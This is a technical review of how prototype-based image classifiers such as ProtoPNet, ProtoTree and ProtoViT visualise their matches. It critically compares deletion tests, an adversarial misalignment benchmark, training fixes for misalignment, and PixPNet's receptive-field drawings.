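In each pair of numbers in the table, the first is for prototypes on their own training photographs and the second is for matching patches in test images.

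| Network | Upsampling | PRP | SmoothGrads |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, VGG19, cropped birds | 82 / 148 | 77 / 139 | 74 / 136 |
| ProtoPNet, ResNet50, cropped birds | 78 / 142 | 62 / 121 | 74 / 132 |
| ProtoPNet, ResNet50, cars | 91 / 176 | 61 / 136 | 68 / 141 |
| ProtoTree, ResNet50, birds | 196 / 190 | 153 / 130 | 181 / 164 |
| ProtoTree, ResNet50, cars | 192 / 181 | 150 / 142 | 175 / 168 |

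Upsampling did worst in every row, for both prototypes and test patches. PRP did best in four rows, and SmoothGrads did best in the VGG19 row.

The result for ProtoTree on birds is the most damaging. An AUDC of 196 means that about 98% of the similarity survived when the researchers blacked out the pixels that upsampling ranked highest. By the last step of the test they had blacked out 2% of the image, or about 1,000 pixels, which is almost exactly the area under one cell of a 7 × 7 grid. This was roughly the spot where ProtoTree places its match, yet the cell's similarity to the prototype had hardly changed. About 77% of the similarity survived when they used PRP to rank the pixels, and about 91% when they used SmoothGrads.

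Upsampling was less bad for ProtoPNet than for ProtoTree. On cars, deleting the patch left 46% of a prototype's similarity with upsampling, against 31% with PRP and 34% with SmoothGrads. The upsampled patches contained pixels that mattered, but the other two methods found more important ones.

### Patches that seem to miss the bird

CUB-200-2011 includes an outline of the bird in every photograph, which Xu-Darme and colleagues used for a second test. They took the top 2% of pixels in each heat map and classed the patch as background if fewer than 5% of those pixels lay inside the outline. The table gives the percentage of background patches, first for prototypes and then for test images.

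| Network | Upsampling | PRP | SmoothGrads |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, VGG19, cropped | 15.4 / 23.3 | 10.0 / 16.6 | 11.4 / 19.9 |
| ProtoPNet, ResNet50, cropped | 2.0 / 8.8 | 1.3 / 8.0 | 1.0 / 6.1 |
| ProtoTree, ResNet50, not cropped | 35.4 / 51.9 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 8.7 / 14.5 |

A user of this ProtoTree who relied on upsampling would conclude that over a third of its prototypes, and over half of its matches in new images, were background. With PRP, only one prototype was background. Xu-Darme and colleagues concluded that upsampling had made the tree falsely appear biased. In one of their examples, the upsampled patches suggest that the tree is comparing branches, but the other two methods also mark the bird.

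If most of the apparent background prototypes in a similar tree are drawing errors, the green leaf that seemed to separate the Gray Catbird from the Black Tern in Nauta and colleagues' tree may well be one too. Xu-Darme and colleagues did not examine that prototype.

For ProtoPNet, the gap between the methods is small, probably because the photographs were cropped. The bird fills much of a cropped photograph, so a misplaced patch will usually still land on it, while in a full photograph the same displacement can move the patch off the bird. We can't use the table to separate this effect from the difference between ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, because every ProtoPNet in the study used cropped photographs.

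The half-cell shift in standard ResNets, about 22 pixels along the diagonal, may contribute to the misses. A round blob of 1,000 pixels has a radius of about 18 pixels, so the blob that ProtoTree draws does not contain the centre of the cell's receptive field. ProtoPNet blends the similarities of neighbouring cells, which can shift the peak in either direction. Nobody seems to have tested how many of the false background patches would disappear if the drawing routine corrected for the half-cell shift.

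A scattered map passes the overlap test more easily than a compact one. Suppose the bird fills a fifth of the photograph. About 200 of 1,000 randomly chosen pixels would then be on the bird, far above the threshold of 50. Random maps would therefore almost never count as background, although they contain no information about the network. PRP and SmoothGrads maps are more scattered than an upsampled blob, so they have some of this advantage. PRP also tends to mark conspicuous edges, which in these photographs often belong to the bird. The figure of 0.5% is therefore poor evidence for PRP by itself. The deletion test gives better evidence that the background patches were wrong, because blacking out the upsampled patches made almost no difference.

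### The size of the effective receptive field

Xu-Darme and colleagues also used deletion to estimate how many pixels a match depends on in practice. They extended the test to 10% of the image, ranking the pixels with PRP, and noted when the average similarity to a prototype fell below 20% of its original value. For ProtoPNet with ResNet50, this happened before they had deleted 2% of the pixels. For ProtoTree, and for ProtoPNet with VGG19, it took about 7%.

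Seven per cent is about 3,500 pixels, while ProtoPNet's rule keeps about 2,500, so even a perfectly placed patch would leave out some of the pixels in question. With ResNet50, a ProtoPNet patch is large enough, so its errors are more likely to be in its position than its size.

These percentages probably underestimate how many pixels contribute to the score. Blacking out a bird's eye might ruin a match with a head prototype even if the beak also contributed, and the test would then count only the eye. An imperfect ranking of the pixels pushes the percentages up, because the researchers would have to delete some irrelevant pixels before reaching the important ones.

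The size of the full receptive field is a poor guide to how many pixels a match depends on. The recurrences give a width of 427 pixels for the standard ResNet50 and 268 for VGG19, yet the matches in ProtoPNet depended on fewer pixels with ResNet50 than with VGG19.

The contrast between ProtoTree and ProtoPNet is harder to interpret. Xu-Darme and colleagues suggest that ProtoTree uses larger areas because all classes share its prototypes, which makes it less likely to focus on very small details. But the deletion test measures similarity, and the two models convert distance into similarity with different formulas, so the formulas may also contribute to the contrast.

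On a prototype's own photograph, the squared distance d² starts at zero, where ProtoPNet's similarity formula is steepest. A deletion that raises d² to 0.01 halves ProtoPNet's similarity, from 9.2 to 4.6. It would lower ProtoTree's by about 10% under Nauta and colleagues' formula, exp(−d), or by 1% under Xu-Darme and colleagues' version, exp(−d²). To reduce the similarity to 20% of its maximum, d² has to reach only 0.19 in ProtoPNet, but 2.6 or 1.6 in ProtoTree, depending on the formula. The same change to the feature map could therefore lower the similarity greatly in ProtoPNet and barely in ProtoTree. Trained networks may differ in their typical distances, which could offset some of this, but the gap between 2% and 7% is weak evidence that ProtoTree's matches cover more of the image.

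The formula would also explain a pattern in the AUDC table that Xu-Darme and colleagues don't discuss. ProtoPNet's values are 58 to 85 points lower for prototypes than for test patches, a gap that ProtoTree's values don't show. A test patch starts some distance from the prototype, where ProtoPNet's formula is flatter. A rise of 0.01 in d² would leave the woodpecker's wing, which scored 4.392, with 87% of its similarity, compared with half for a prototype.

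Every method in a row of the table is tested on the same network and images with the same formula. This problem therefore does not affect the ranking of the three methods, but comparisons down a column need caution.

The supplement to a later version of the study, *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues, 2023), adds that ProtoTree's prototypes vary a good deal in how much of the image must be deleted before their similarity drops sharply. Hardly any lost much similarity when the deletions covered 1% of the image or less, but between about 1.5% and 5%, one prototype after another did. The size of the area had no visible relation to a prototype's depth in the tree, so the results give no sign that the deeper nodes, which separate the most similar birds, depend on finer details.

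### Whether deletion is a fair test

A photograph with black specks is unlike anything in the training set, so if the similarity falls, the deleted pixels may have been important, or the network may have reacted to the damage. This objection applies to all deletion tests. *EvalAttAI* (2023) points out that training does not prepare models to interpret missing pixels, and *Poly-CAM* (2022) warns that deletion tends to produce images unlike natural ones. According to *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (2024), this difference from natural images can make the test rank poor maps above better ones, depending on how much of the image changes.

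Xu-Darme and colleagues knew of the problem, so they deleted no more than 2% of the image. Their estimate of the effective receptive field went up to 10%, so it is less protected from the problem.

Even with the cap, the test deletes differently shaped regions for different methods. Upsampling ranks the pixels of a smooth blob highest, so the test blacks out one solid patch. PRP and SmoothGrads, even after blurring, select many small clumps. Blacking those out creates far more edges, and convolutional networks are sensitive to edges, so some of the advantage of PRP and SmoothGrads could come from this extra disturbance.

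None of the usual remedies is fully satisfactory. One is to retrain the network on images with deleted pixels, so that such images are no longer unfamiliar to it. Srinivas and Fleuret object that the retrained network may learn to use parts of the image that the original ignored, and the test would then no longer explain the original. *Poly-CAM* falls back on visual assessment as the standard for comparing heat maps. Visual assessment is unreliable for prototype networks, because a tidy patch on a bird's head looks convincing whether or not the network used the head.

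A random baseline is more useful. *EvalAttAI* counts a heat map as good only if deleting pixels in the order it ranks them does significantly more damage than deleting pixels at random. Xu-Darme and colleagues added such a comparison, called RandGrads, in the later version of their study, a shorter workshop paper. RandGrads gives every pixel a random value and then applies the same blur as for PRP and SmoothGrads, so the deleted pixels form small clumps all over the image. The table shows the average share of the similarity that remained after deletion.

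| Network | Prototypes: upsampling | Prototypes: random | Test patches: upsampling | Test patches: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, VGG19, cropped birds | 0.41 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| ProtoPNet, ResNet50, cropped birds | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| ProtoPNet, ResNet50, cars | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| ProtoTree, ResNet50, birds | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| ProtoTree, ResNet50, cars | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

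For ProtoTree, upsampling did barely better than the random baseline, which confirms the criticism of it. Random deletion lowered ProtoTree's similarities by only 1% to 3%, so black specks alone have little effect. In the same networks, deletion by PRP's ranking lowered the similarities by 22% to 35%. Most of that drop must therefore come from where the specks were placed.

For ProtoPNet, the baseline partly restores the case for upsampling, because on cropped birds, deleting upsampling's patches lowered similarity far more than deleting random specks did. But deleting random specks still lowered the prototypes' similarity by 23% on birds and 40% on cars, probably because the similarity formula is so steep near a perfect match. On cars, PRP's lead over upsampling was 15 percentage points, smaller than the drop from random specks, so some of that lead could be due to the pattern of deletion.

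A stricter control would black out the same number of pixels at random near the best cell. If this had as much effect as blacking out the pixels PRP selects, PRP would have found the right region but not the right pixels within it. Xu-Darme and colleagues did not run this control. Their results are therefore stronger evidence that PRP finds the part of the image that matters than that it ranks individual pixels correctly.

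### What changed between the two versions

The workshop paper reports the AUDC on a scale from 0 to 1, which is the original figure divided by 200. After conversion, 29 of the 30 values that both versions report agree to within rounding. The exception is PRP on ProtoTree's bird prototypes, where 153 converts to 0.77 but the workshop paper reports 0.78. A few entries in the overlap table also differ by about 0.1 percentage points. These differences don't affect the conclusions. The workshop paper's formula for the ratio mistakenly divides the old similarity by the new, but its explanation and numbers follow the correct definition.

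To explain why the three methods had such similar AUDCs on cropped birds, the first version suggested that cropping makes it harder to miss the important pixels "even with a random guess". The baseline then showed that a random guess does much worse, leaving 77% of a prototype's similarity where upsampling left about 40%. The workshop paper keeps the explanation about cropping but drops the phrase about a random guess. Cropping remains a good explanation of the small gap in the overlap test, but it is a weaker one for the deletion test, where upsampling evidently located the important pixels better than random selection did.

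The workshop paper also reports a wide spread around each average, such as 0.78 ± 0.28 for PRP on ProtoTree's bird prototypes. If the second number is a standard deviation over about 200 prototypes, the uncertainty of the average is only about 0.02, so chance variation in which prototypes the tree learned does not explain the difference from upsampling's 0.98. The difference could still depend on the particular network, because the study seems to have trained only one for each row.

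Some of the same researchers later addressed both weaknesses in a software library for prototype networks, described in *CaBRNet, an open-source library for developing and evaluating Case-Based Reasoning Models* (Xu-Darme, Varasse and colleagues, 2024). They planned to publish at least three trained models for every configuration and had already released six ProtoTrees. The library also includes a "dual perturbation", which alters the patch in one run and everything except the patch in another. The second run can show whether pixels outside the patch matter too, which deleting the patch alone can't show.

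### The choice of PRP in later evaluations

The study influenced how other researchers draw prototypes. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025) applied 22 measures of interpretability to ProtoPNet and two of its successors, ProtoPool and PIP-Net. The original versions of all three use upsampling. Schlinge and colleagues replaced it with PRP, citing Xu-Darme and colleagues' comparison and the objection that upsampling ignores how the backbone extracts features. This choice affects the results of measures that depend on how the prototype is drawn, such as how much of a patch lies on background or whether a prototype keeps to one part of the bird.

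The evidence for this choice is good for ProtoPNet, because Schlinge and colleagues used a ResNet50 backbone, and PRP had the lowest AUDC with that backbone. The evidence doesn't directly cover the other two models, which Xu-Darme and colleagues didn't test. PIP-Net also has no stored prototype vectors, since it treats each channel of the feature map as a prototype.

Schlinge and colleagues checked PRP on ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net, using the bird images. They drew a box around the top 5% of pixels in each PRP map, added slight noise to the image outside the box, and measured how much the similarities and the maps changed. If the box had contained everything relevant, the changes would have been small. They describe the results as mixed. PRP fitted PIP-Net best and ProtoPNet second best, and was less reliable for ProtoPool. They concluded that ProtoPNet's prototypes respond to broader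 regions of the image than PRP fully captures. They did not test upsampled maps this way, so their results do not show whether PRP kept its advantage over upsampling.

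## A benchmark that changes the image outside the highlighted box

Deletion tests examine the pixels that a heat map ranks highest. In *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) instead test the pixels outside the highlighted box. They leave the box unchanged, alter the pixels around it to lower the prototype's similarity as much as possible, and measure how much the match changes. If the similarity depended only on the box, these edits would have no effect.

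### A definition of misalignment

Let S(x) be the similarity map of a prototype on an image x. Enlarge the map to the size of the image, and let the mask be the set of pixels above its 90th percentile. Sacha and colleagues define spatial misalignment as

Δ = max ‖S(x) − S(x′)‖

Here x′ is any image identical to x inside the mask, and the bars stand for the overall size of the difference between the two maps. Misalignment is therefore the largest change in the similarity map that edits outside the mask can cause.

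Taken literally, this definition is too strict, because S(x) is the whole grid of similarities, including the cells outside the mask. Even if each cell depended only on the square beneath it, painting over the background would change the background cells and make Δ positive. ProtoPNet's classifier uses the similarity of the best cell, and the benchmark built on the definition mostly tracks that cell and the box around it.

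### The attack

Trying every possible edit is impossible, so the benchmark searches for a damaging one. For each test image, it works as follows.

1. Find the prototype with the highest similarity score on the image.
2. Enlarge its similarity map and draw the smallest rectangle that contains every pixel above the 90th percentile.
3. Compute the gradient of the score at each pixel, and shift the pixels outside the rectangle slightly in the direction that lowers the score.
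4. If a pixel's total change exceeds a set limit, cut it back to the limit.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there have been 40 rounds, then run the altered image through the network.

Steps 3 to 5 are projected gradient descent, a standard way to make adversarial examples, which are images with small changes designed to mislead a network. Each pixel can change by at most 0.01 per round and 0.4 in total, so it reaches the total limit only if all 40 shifts go the same way. Sacha and colleagues don't give the scale of the pixel values, which determines how visible the edits are. On a scale from 0 to 1, a change of 0.4 is 40% of the full range. After the usual normalisation for ImageNet networks, it is about 9%.

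The benchmark's box favors the networks because it is larger than the original. ProtoPNet's rule keeps the top 5% of pixels, whereas the benchmark keeps the top 10%, which is about 5,000 pixels, or a square about 71 pixels on a side. The rectangle around them usually protects even more. With the smaller original box, an attacker could change everything the benchmark allows and more, so the worst case would be at least as bad.

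### Four measures

Let b(x) be the prototype's box on the original image x, and b(x′) its box on the altered image x′. Let g be the prototype's similarity score, and r the number of prototypes from other classes that score higher. All averages are over the test images.

- Prototypical part location change: PLC = 1 − average of |b(x) ∩ b(x′)| / |b(x) ∪ b(x′)|
- Prototypical part activation change: PAC = average of (g(x) − g(x′)) / g(x)
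- Prototypical part rank change: PRC = average of r(x′) − r(x)
- Accuracy change: AC = accuracy on the original images − accuracy on the altered images

Lower is better for all four measures. PLC compares the area the two boxes share with the total area they cover, and is reported as a percentage. A PLC of 24 could mean that every box slid sideways by about 14% of its width, or 10 pixels for a box 71 pixels wide. It could also mean that 76% of the boxes didn't move and the rest no longer overlap their original positions, which would be a more serious fault. PAC is also a percentage, so a prototype whose score drops from 6 to 4.5 has a PAC of 25. PRC is a number of prototypes, and AC is in percentage points.

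Sacha and colleagues applied the benchmark to ProtoPNet, ProtoTree, TesNet and ProtoPool. TesNet projects each cell's vector onto a prototype instead of measuring the distance between them, and ProtoPool lets classes share prototypes. The results are averages over three training runs.

| Network and images | PLC | PAC | PRC | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, ResNet34, birds | 24.0 | 23.7 | 13.5 | 76.4 | 68.2 |
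| TesNet, ResNet34, birds | 16.0 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 81.6 | 75.8 |
| ProtoPool, ResNet34, birds | 31.8 | 11.2 | 4.5 | 80.8 | 76.0 |
| ProtoTree, ResNet34, birds | 27.7 | 6.5 | 12.7 | 82.5 | 70.4 |
| ProtoPNet, VGG16, birds | 17.9 | 7.0 | 1.2 | 71.0 | 64.9 |
| TesNet, VGG16, birds | 15.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 79.3 | 72.6 |
| ProtoPNet, cars | 35.3 | 28.4 | 6.4 | 88.1 | 78.1 |
| TesNet, cars | 15.3 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 91.8 | 86.6 |

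ProtoPNet with ResNet34 lost almost a quarter of its best similarity score on birds, although every pixel in the box was the same as before. The attack aimed only to lower one prototype's score, yet it also cost the networks between 4.8 and 12.1 percentage points of accuracy. (In some rows of the paper, the printed accuracy change is not the difference between the two accuracies. For ProtoPNet with VGG16, for example, the difference is 6.1 points, but the printed figure is 4.8.)

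ProtoPNet had much lower PAC and PRC with VGG16 than with ResNet34. Sacha and colleagues attribute this to VGG's narrower receptive field, which is plausible. But accuracy did not consistently fall less with VGG16. ProtoPNet lost 6.1 points with VGG16 and 8.2 with ResNet34, while TesNet lost 6.7 with VGG16 and 5.8 with ResNet34.

### Worst cases and ordinary photographs

The search gives only a lower bound on misalignment, because it may miss the most damaging edit. It also tests only one prototype per image and tries only to lower one score, whereas the definition covers any change to the map. A better attack might therefore lower TesNet's scores further than its PAC of 3.4 suggests.

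On the other hand, such an edit will not occur by chance in a real photograph of a bird. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of pixel values, and the roughly 45,000 pixels outside the box all have tiny weights of the same size w, some positive and some negative. If an attacker shifts every pixel by δ in the harmful direction, the effects add up to 45,000 × wδ. If the shifts go up or down at random, most of the effects cancel, and the typical total is √45,000 × wδ, or about 212 × wδ. The attack is then some 200 times as strong as random noise of the same size. Real networks are not weighted sums, but in them too, an attacker can combine many negligible influences into a large one.

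A high PAC therefore means that a score doesn't depend only on the box. It doesn't measure how much the surroundings contributed to the score of the unaltered photograph, which a user looking at the explanation would want to know. Useful controls would be random noise of the same strength outside the box and the same attack on an equal number of pixels inside it, but the published results include neither.

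### PAC and the similarity formula

PAC is a poor way to compare networks that compute similarity differently. The benchmark always attacks the most active prototype, so with ProtoPNet it tends to start near a perfect match, where the similarity formula is steepest.

A small increase in distance can noticeably lower a ProtoPNet score. In Chen and colleagues' example, the head of a red-bellied woodpecker scored 6.499, which corresponds to a squared distance of about 0.0014 if ε is 0.0001. Raising the squared distance to about 0.0070 would lower the score by 23.7%, ProtoPNet's average PAC on birds. The same increase would lower ProtoTree's similarity by only 4.5% under the formula exp(−d), where d is the unsquared distance, or 0.6% under exp(−d²). ProtoTree's PAC of 6.5 therefore doesn't show that it depends less on the surroundings than ProtoPNet does, and its accuracy fell further than ProtoPNet's.

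ProtoTree's similarity score also barely changed when Xu-Darme and colleagues blacked out the upsampled patch itself. They used a different backbone, so the two results are not strictly comparable. Still, the score hardly responds to either deletion inside the patch or an attack outside it, so it is probably insensitive to image changes in general.

PRC avoids this problem because it depends only on the order of the scores, and stretching or compressing a scale that all the prototypes share doesn't change their order. But it does depend on how many prototypes there are. ProtoPNet has about ten times as many as ProtoTree on the bird dataset, so falling 12.7 places in ProtoTree is far worse than falling 13.5 places in ProtoPNet. ProtoTree's classes also share prototypes, so it's unclear which ones belong to "other classes".

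PLC has a different weakness. The box encloses the top 10% of a 7 × 7 map, or about five cells, but ProtoPNet's classifier uses only the highest-scoring one. The box can therefore move because a lower-scoring cell changed, even if the highest-scoring cell and its score stayed the same. A heat map that always highlighted the middle of the image would have a perfect PLC of zero.

### Why TesNet did well

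Sacha and colleagues suspected that TesNet's low PAC might come from its training losses, which keep prototypes of the same class at right angles to one another and keep the classes apart. When they retrained the network, PAC fell from 3.4 to 2.2 without the orthogonality loss and to 1.6 without either loss, so the losses can't be the reason. They concluded that the similarity function was probably responsible.

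That could mean that training with projections produces features that depend less on the surroundings, or that the features are just as easy to disturb but the disturbance affects the score less. A projection is linear, so it has no steep region like the one in ProtoPNet's formula, and moving a cell's vector by a given amount has the same effect on the similarity whether the match is close or poor.

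TesNet seems to be more robust than ProtoPNet, but by less than the difference in PAC would suggest. ProtoPNet's PAC on birds is seven times TesNet's, but its loss of accuracy is only 1.4 times as large (8.2 points against 5.8). TesNet's advantage isn't purely a matter of scale, however, since its PRC was 2.9 and ProtoPNet's was 13.5, with a similar number of prototypes per class.

### Training the network to match the box

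PRP changes the heat map without changing the network. Sacha and colleagues instead propose keeping the upsampled box and training the network to depend on what is in it. Their method adds a second pass for each training image.

1. Run the image through the network and choose a prototype of the correct class at random.
2. Enlarge its similarity map, and set every pixel of the image at or below the map's 90th percentile to zero.
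3. Run the masked image through the network and compute the prototype's similarity map again.
4. Add λ × ‖S(x) − S(x_masked)‖ to the training loss, where λ sets how much the difference counts.

They combine this alignment loss with masking augmentation, which damages random parts of the training images. Half of the images get one to six damaged rectangles, each with sides 10% to 50% of the image's width and height. They add noise to each rectangle or replace it with grey or pure noise. The network has to classify birds with parts of the picture missing, so it can't rely too heavily on any one combination of distant regions.

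The researchers tried λ at 0, 0.1, 1, 5 and 10, with and without masking. For birds, the table shows the variant they considered best for each network, along with masking alone for ProtoPNet. For cars, it shows two variants of ProtoPNet.

| Network and training | PLC | PAC | PRC | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, birds, masking only | 16.7 | 5.0 | 1.8 | 78.6 | 77.0 |
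| ProtoPNet, birds, masking and λ = 10 | 8.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 76.5 | 74.0 |
| TesNet, birds, masking only | 9.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 82.6 | 81.5 |
| ProtoPool, birds, masking and λ = 10 | 30.0 | 8.4 | 4.1 | 81.2 | 77.4 |
| ProtoTree, birds, masking and λ = 1 | 20.7 | 1.7 | 6.2 | 82.9 | 78.0 |
| ProtoPNet, cars, masking only | 35.2 | 28.3 | 6.6 | 88.1 | 77.8 |
| ProtoPNet, cars, masking and λ = 10 | 12.5 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 88.0 | 86.4 |

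For ProtoPNet on birds, the combination reduced PAC from 23.7 to 1.7 and PLC from 24.0 to 8.5 with no loss of ordinary accuracy. The alignment loss lengthens training by about 40% on average because of the second pass, while masking adds almost no time.

Masking accounted for most of the improvement on birds. Without the alignment loss, it reduced ProtoPNet's PAC to 5.0 and its PRC to 1.8, and it gave higher accuracy than masking and the loss together, both before and after the attack. TesNet's best variant didn't use the alignment loss. On cars, masking alone barely changed ProtoPNet's results, and only the combination made it robust. Sacha and colleagues describe the trends on cars as similar to those on birds, which is true of the combination but not of masking alone.

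Results with the alignment loss alone show that PAC can fall sharply while the attack still harms classification as much as before. For ProtoPNet on cars, λ = 1 without masking reduced PAC from 28.4 to 2.1, but PRC rose from 6.4 to 12.4, and accuracy after the attack was 78.1%, the same as with ordinary training.

One possible reason is that the loss compares whole similarity maps, including cells whose own pixels are now blank. A network can reduce the difference by making its best match independent of the surroundings, as intended, but also by flattening all its similarities so that nothing changes them much. Flattening would improve PAC without making the explanation more local. We can't tell from the published figures how much this happened, because they don't include the underlying distances.

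ProtoPool hardly benefited. Its PLC improved from 31.8 to 30.0 and its PRC from 4.5 to 4.1, changes about as large as the variation between training runs, and its PAC improved only from 11.2 to 8.4. Sacha and colleagues suggest that this is related to ProtoPool's "focal similarity", which Schlinge and colleagues give as the highest value in the similarity map minus the map's average. A ProtoPool score therefore depends on every cell in the map, and training cannot remove that dependence. A background edit that raises the average will lower the score even if the highest value stays the same.

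Too much weight on the alignment loss can also reduce a network's accuracy. With masking and λ = 10, ProtoTree's ordinary accuracy was 72.4%, about ten points below its usual level. A soft mask, which dims pixels in proportion to their similarity instead of removing them, generally did not improve alignment in TesNet and ProtoTree.

### Vision transformers

The benchmark has since become a standard way to compare prototype networks built on vision transformers. A vision transformer divides the image into patches, represents each patch by a vector called a token, and repeatedly mixes information between all the tokens through attention. Every token can therefore depend on the whole image, as every cell can in ResNet34.

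*Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers* (Ma, Donnelly and colleagues, 2024) introduced ProtoViT, whose prototypes each consist of up to four smaller ones that match neighbouring tokens. ProtoViT shows a match by outlining those tokens' patches. This removes the false resolution of upsampling, but it still relies on the assumption that a token represents its own patch.

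Ma and colleagues used the benchmark to test that assumption on birds. ProtoViT had a PLC of 21.7, a PAC of 2.9 and a PRC of 1.3, and its accuracy fell from 85.4% to 82.8%. They concluded that it is at least as robust as prototype networks with convolutional backbones, but conceded that it is "not completely immune to location misalignment". The small loss of accuracy is good evidence for their conclusion. PAC is weaker evidence, because ProtoViT adds up cosine similarities, which lack the steep region of ProtoPNet's similarity formula.

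Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues (2026), in *ProtoQuant*, leave a pretrained backbone unchanged and learn a codebook, a list of vectors that serve as prototypes. They report these results on the benchmark:

| Network | PLC | PAC | PRC | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoQuant, ConvNeXt-Tiny | 11.72 | 6.80 | 0.34 | 87.92 | 86.19 |
| ProtoQuant, DeiT-Small (transformer) | 20.30 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 85.21 | 84.86 |
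| InfoDisent (transformer) | 0.37 | 0.11 | 13.66 | 83.66 | 67.21 |

InfoDisent, another method that adds prototypes to an unchanged backbone, is the clearest case of the measures giving conflicting results. It looks almost perfectly aligned on PLC and PAC alone, because its box and top score hardly moved, but its accuracy fell by 16.45 points.

ProtoQuant's own PAC of 0.07 also needs careful interpretation. Janusz and colleagues describe it as an improvement of "several orders of magnitude", and they attribute the difference between their two backbones to global attention being more stable than the local receptive fields of convolutional networks. This explanation is strange because a wider reach allows more interference from the surroundings. ConvNeXt-Tiny is also not local in the relevant sense, since its receptive field is several times wider than the image.

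The scoring formula may be part of the reason. ProtoQuant applies a softmax, so the codes' scores at each cell sum to 1. If one code outweighs all the others together by 1,000 to 1, its score is 0.999. An attack that cuts this ratio to 100 to 1 lowers the score only to 0.990, a PAC of 0.9. This explanation assumes that ProtoQuant's scores are this close to 1, which would have to be checked.

The loss of only 0.35 points of accuracy doesn't depend on the formula in the same way, and it is impressive. The loss may be small partly because ProtoQuant spreads each decision over many codes, so lowering the score of one code can't do much harm. With ConvNeXt-Tiny, ProtoQuant was 87.76% accurate with its full codebook but only 67.21% accurate when the researchers kept just the ten most heavily weighted codes per class without further training.

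### Copied errors and changed names

Both transformer papers compare their networks only with the ordinary versions of the older ones, not the ones that Sacha and colleagues trained to be robust. TesNet with masking had a PAC of 0.1 and a PRC of 0.4, and it lost 1.1 points of accuracy. These results are better than ProtoViT's on all three measures and close to those of ProtoQuant with a transformer. Its PLC of 9.0 is better than either network's.

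Ma and colleagues also report the wrong figures for ProtoTree. They give it a PAC of 23.7, a PRC of 13.5 and accuracies of 76.4% and 68.2%, which are ProtoPNet's results. Only the PLC is ProtoTree's. The same row appears in Janusz and colleagues' table. The error makes ProtoTree's PAC look nearly four times as high as it was, and its loss of accuracy a third smaller.

The abbreviations PLC and PAC have different meanings in QuanProto, the software library by Schlinge and colleagues. They renamed the original PLC as VLC and the original PAC as PSC, and gave the old names to new measures. Their PLC is the number of grid steps that the best cell moves, and their PAC is the change in the similarity values of the whole map. They also averaged over the five most active prototypes in each image. Their test uses slight random noise instead of a targeted attack, so low values in QuanProto don't mean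 that a network would do well on the original benchmark.

*ProtoMask* (2025) evaluates its networks with part of QuanProto and uses VLC with PRP maps. This measures whether the highlighted region moves, but not whether the prototype's score changes when the region stays in place.

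## PixPNet: limiting how much of the image each prototype can see

Sacha and colleagues' training made prototypes depend less on pixels outside the highlighted box, but it cannot guarantee that they ignore those pixels. The architecture of a convolutional network can give such a guarantee, because each cell of the feature map depends only on pixels inside its receptive field. Carmichael and colleagues used this property to build PixPNet (Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Network). PixPNet shortens the backbone so that a cell's receptive field covers only part of the image, and it shows the user that receptive field instead of the upsampled box.

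### Position and extent

Carmichael and colleagues object to the original drawing because a cell's position in the grid need not correspond to a position in the image, and because the match is not confined to the small box.

Their thought experiment of a transposed feature map illustrates the objection about position. If the best match is in column 2 and row 6 of a 7 × 7 grid, upsampling puts the colour in the lower left of the image, around pixel (48, 176). If the grid's rows and columns are then swapped, the colour moves to the upper right, around pixel (176, 48), although the matching vector still comes from the lower left. The example shows that drawing the heat map this way has no justification, but it doesn't show that the map usually points to the wrong place.

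The objection about extent is based on the mean receptive field, the share of the image that an average cell can depend on. This share is 100% for most backbones in earlier work, so Carmichael and colleagues conclude that existing prototype networks localise to the entire image in most cases. Their table for Stanford Cars lists ProtoPNet with VGG19 at 100%, which must be an error, because the same table gives 70.4% for the same layers in PixPNet.

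### Tracing each cell back to its pixels

PixPNet's visualization starts with FunctionalRF, an algorithm that finds the exact receptive field of every cell (Carmichael et al.).

1. List the network's operations in an order that puts each one after the operations that feed it.
2. Assign to each input pixel a receptive field that contains only that pixel.
3. For each operation in turn, find which earlier values each output uses, and combine their receptive fields.
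4. Merge the resulting blocks of pixels into larger blocks where possible.

For example, the output of a 5 × 5 convolution at position (3, 3) uses rows 1 to 5 and columns 1 to 5. The recurrences used earlier for VGG19 give the width of a receptive field in a simple chain of layers. FunctionalRF also handles branches, and it would handle a transposition correctly because each cell would keep its receptive field when it moved.

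To show where a prototype matches, PixPNet marks the whole receptive field of the best cell. Its heat map also includes the other cells. If s_c is the similarity at cell c and T_c(p) is a weight that is highest in the middle of that cell's receptive field, the value at pixel p is

M(p) = max of s_c · T_c(p), over all cells c whose receptive field contains p

Carmichael and colleagues take the maximum instead of an average because the network uses only the best match. T_c is a Gaussian, or bell curve, whose standard deviation equals the longer side of the field.

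If the cell in the second row and third column of VGG19's grid has a similarity of 4 and no other cell exceeds 3, upsampling places a blob around pixel (80, 48). Assuming the blob is symmetrical, ProtoPNet's box runs from about pixel 55 to 105 horizontally and from 23 to 73 vertically, covering 5% of the image.

In PixPNet's drawing, the same cell colours pixels 0 to 214 across and 0 to 182 down, or 78% of the image. The standard deviation is 214 pixels, so the weight falls only from 1 in the middle of the field to about 0.81 at its corners. The cell therefore contributes at least 3.2 everywhere in its field, more than any other cell can. The other cells are visible only in strips along the right and bottom edges. The result is an almost uniform rectangle that doesn't show which part of the bird matched.

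The drawing is useful only when the receptive fields are small. VGG13 cut off after its fourth pooling layer produces a 14 × 14 grid, and the recurrences give a field 76 pixels wide. For the cell centred on pixel (72, 56), close to the one above, the drawing colours pixels 34 to 110 across and 18 to 94 down, or 11.5% of the image. ProtoPNet's box would still cover about 5% of the image, less than half the area this cell can depend on.

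### Choosing where to cut

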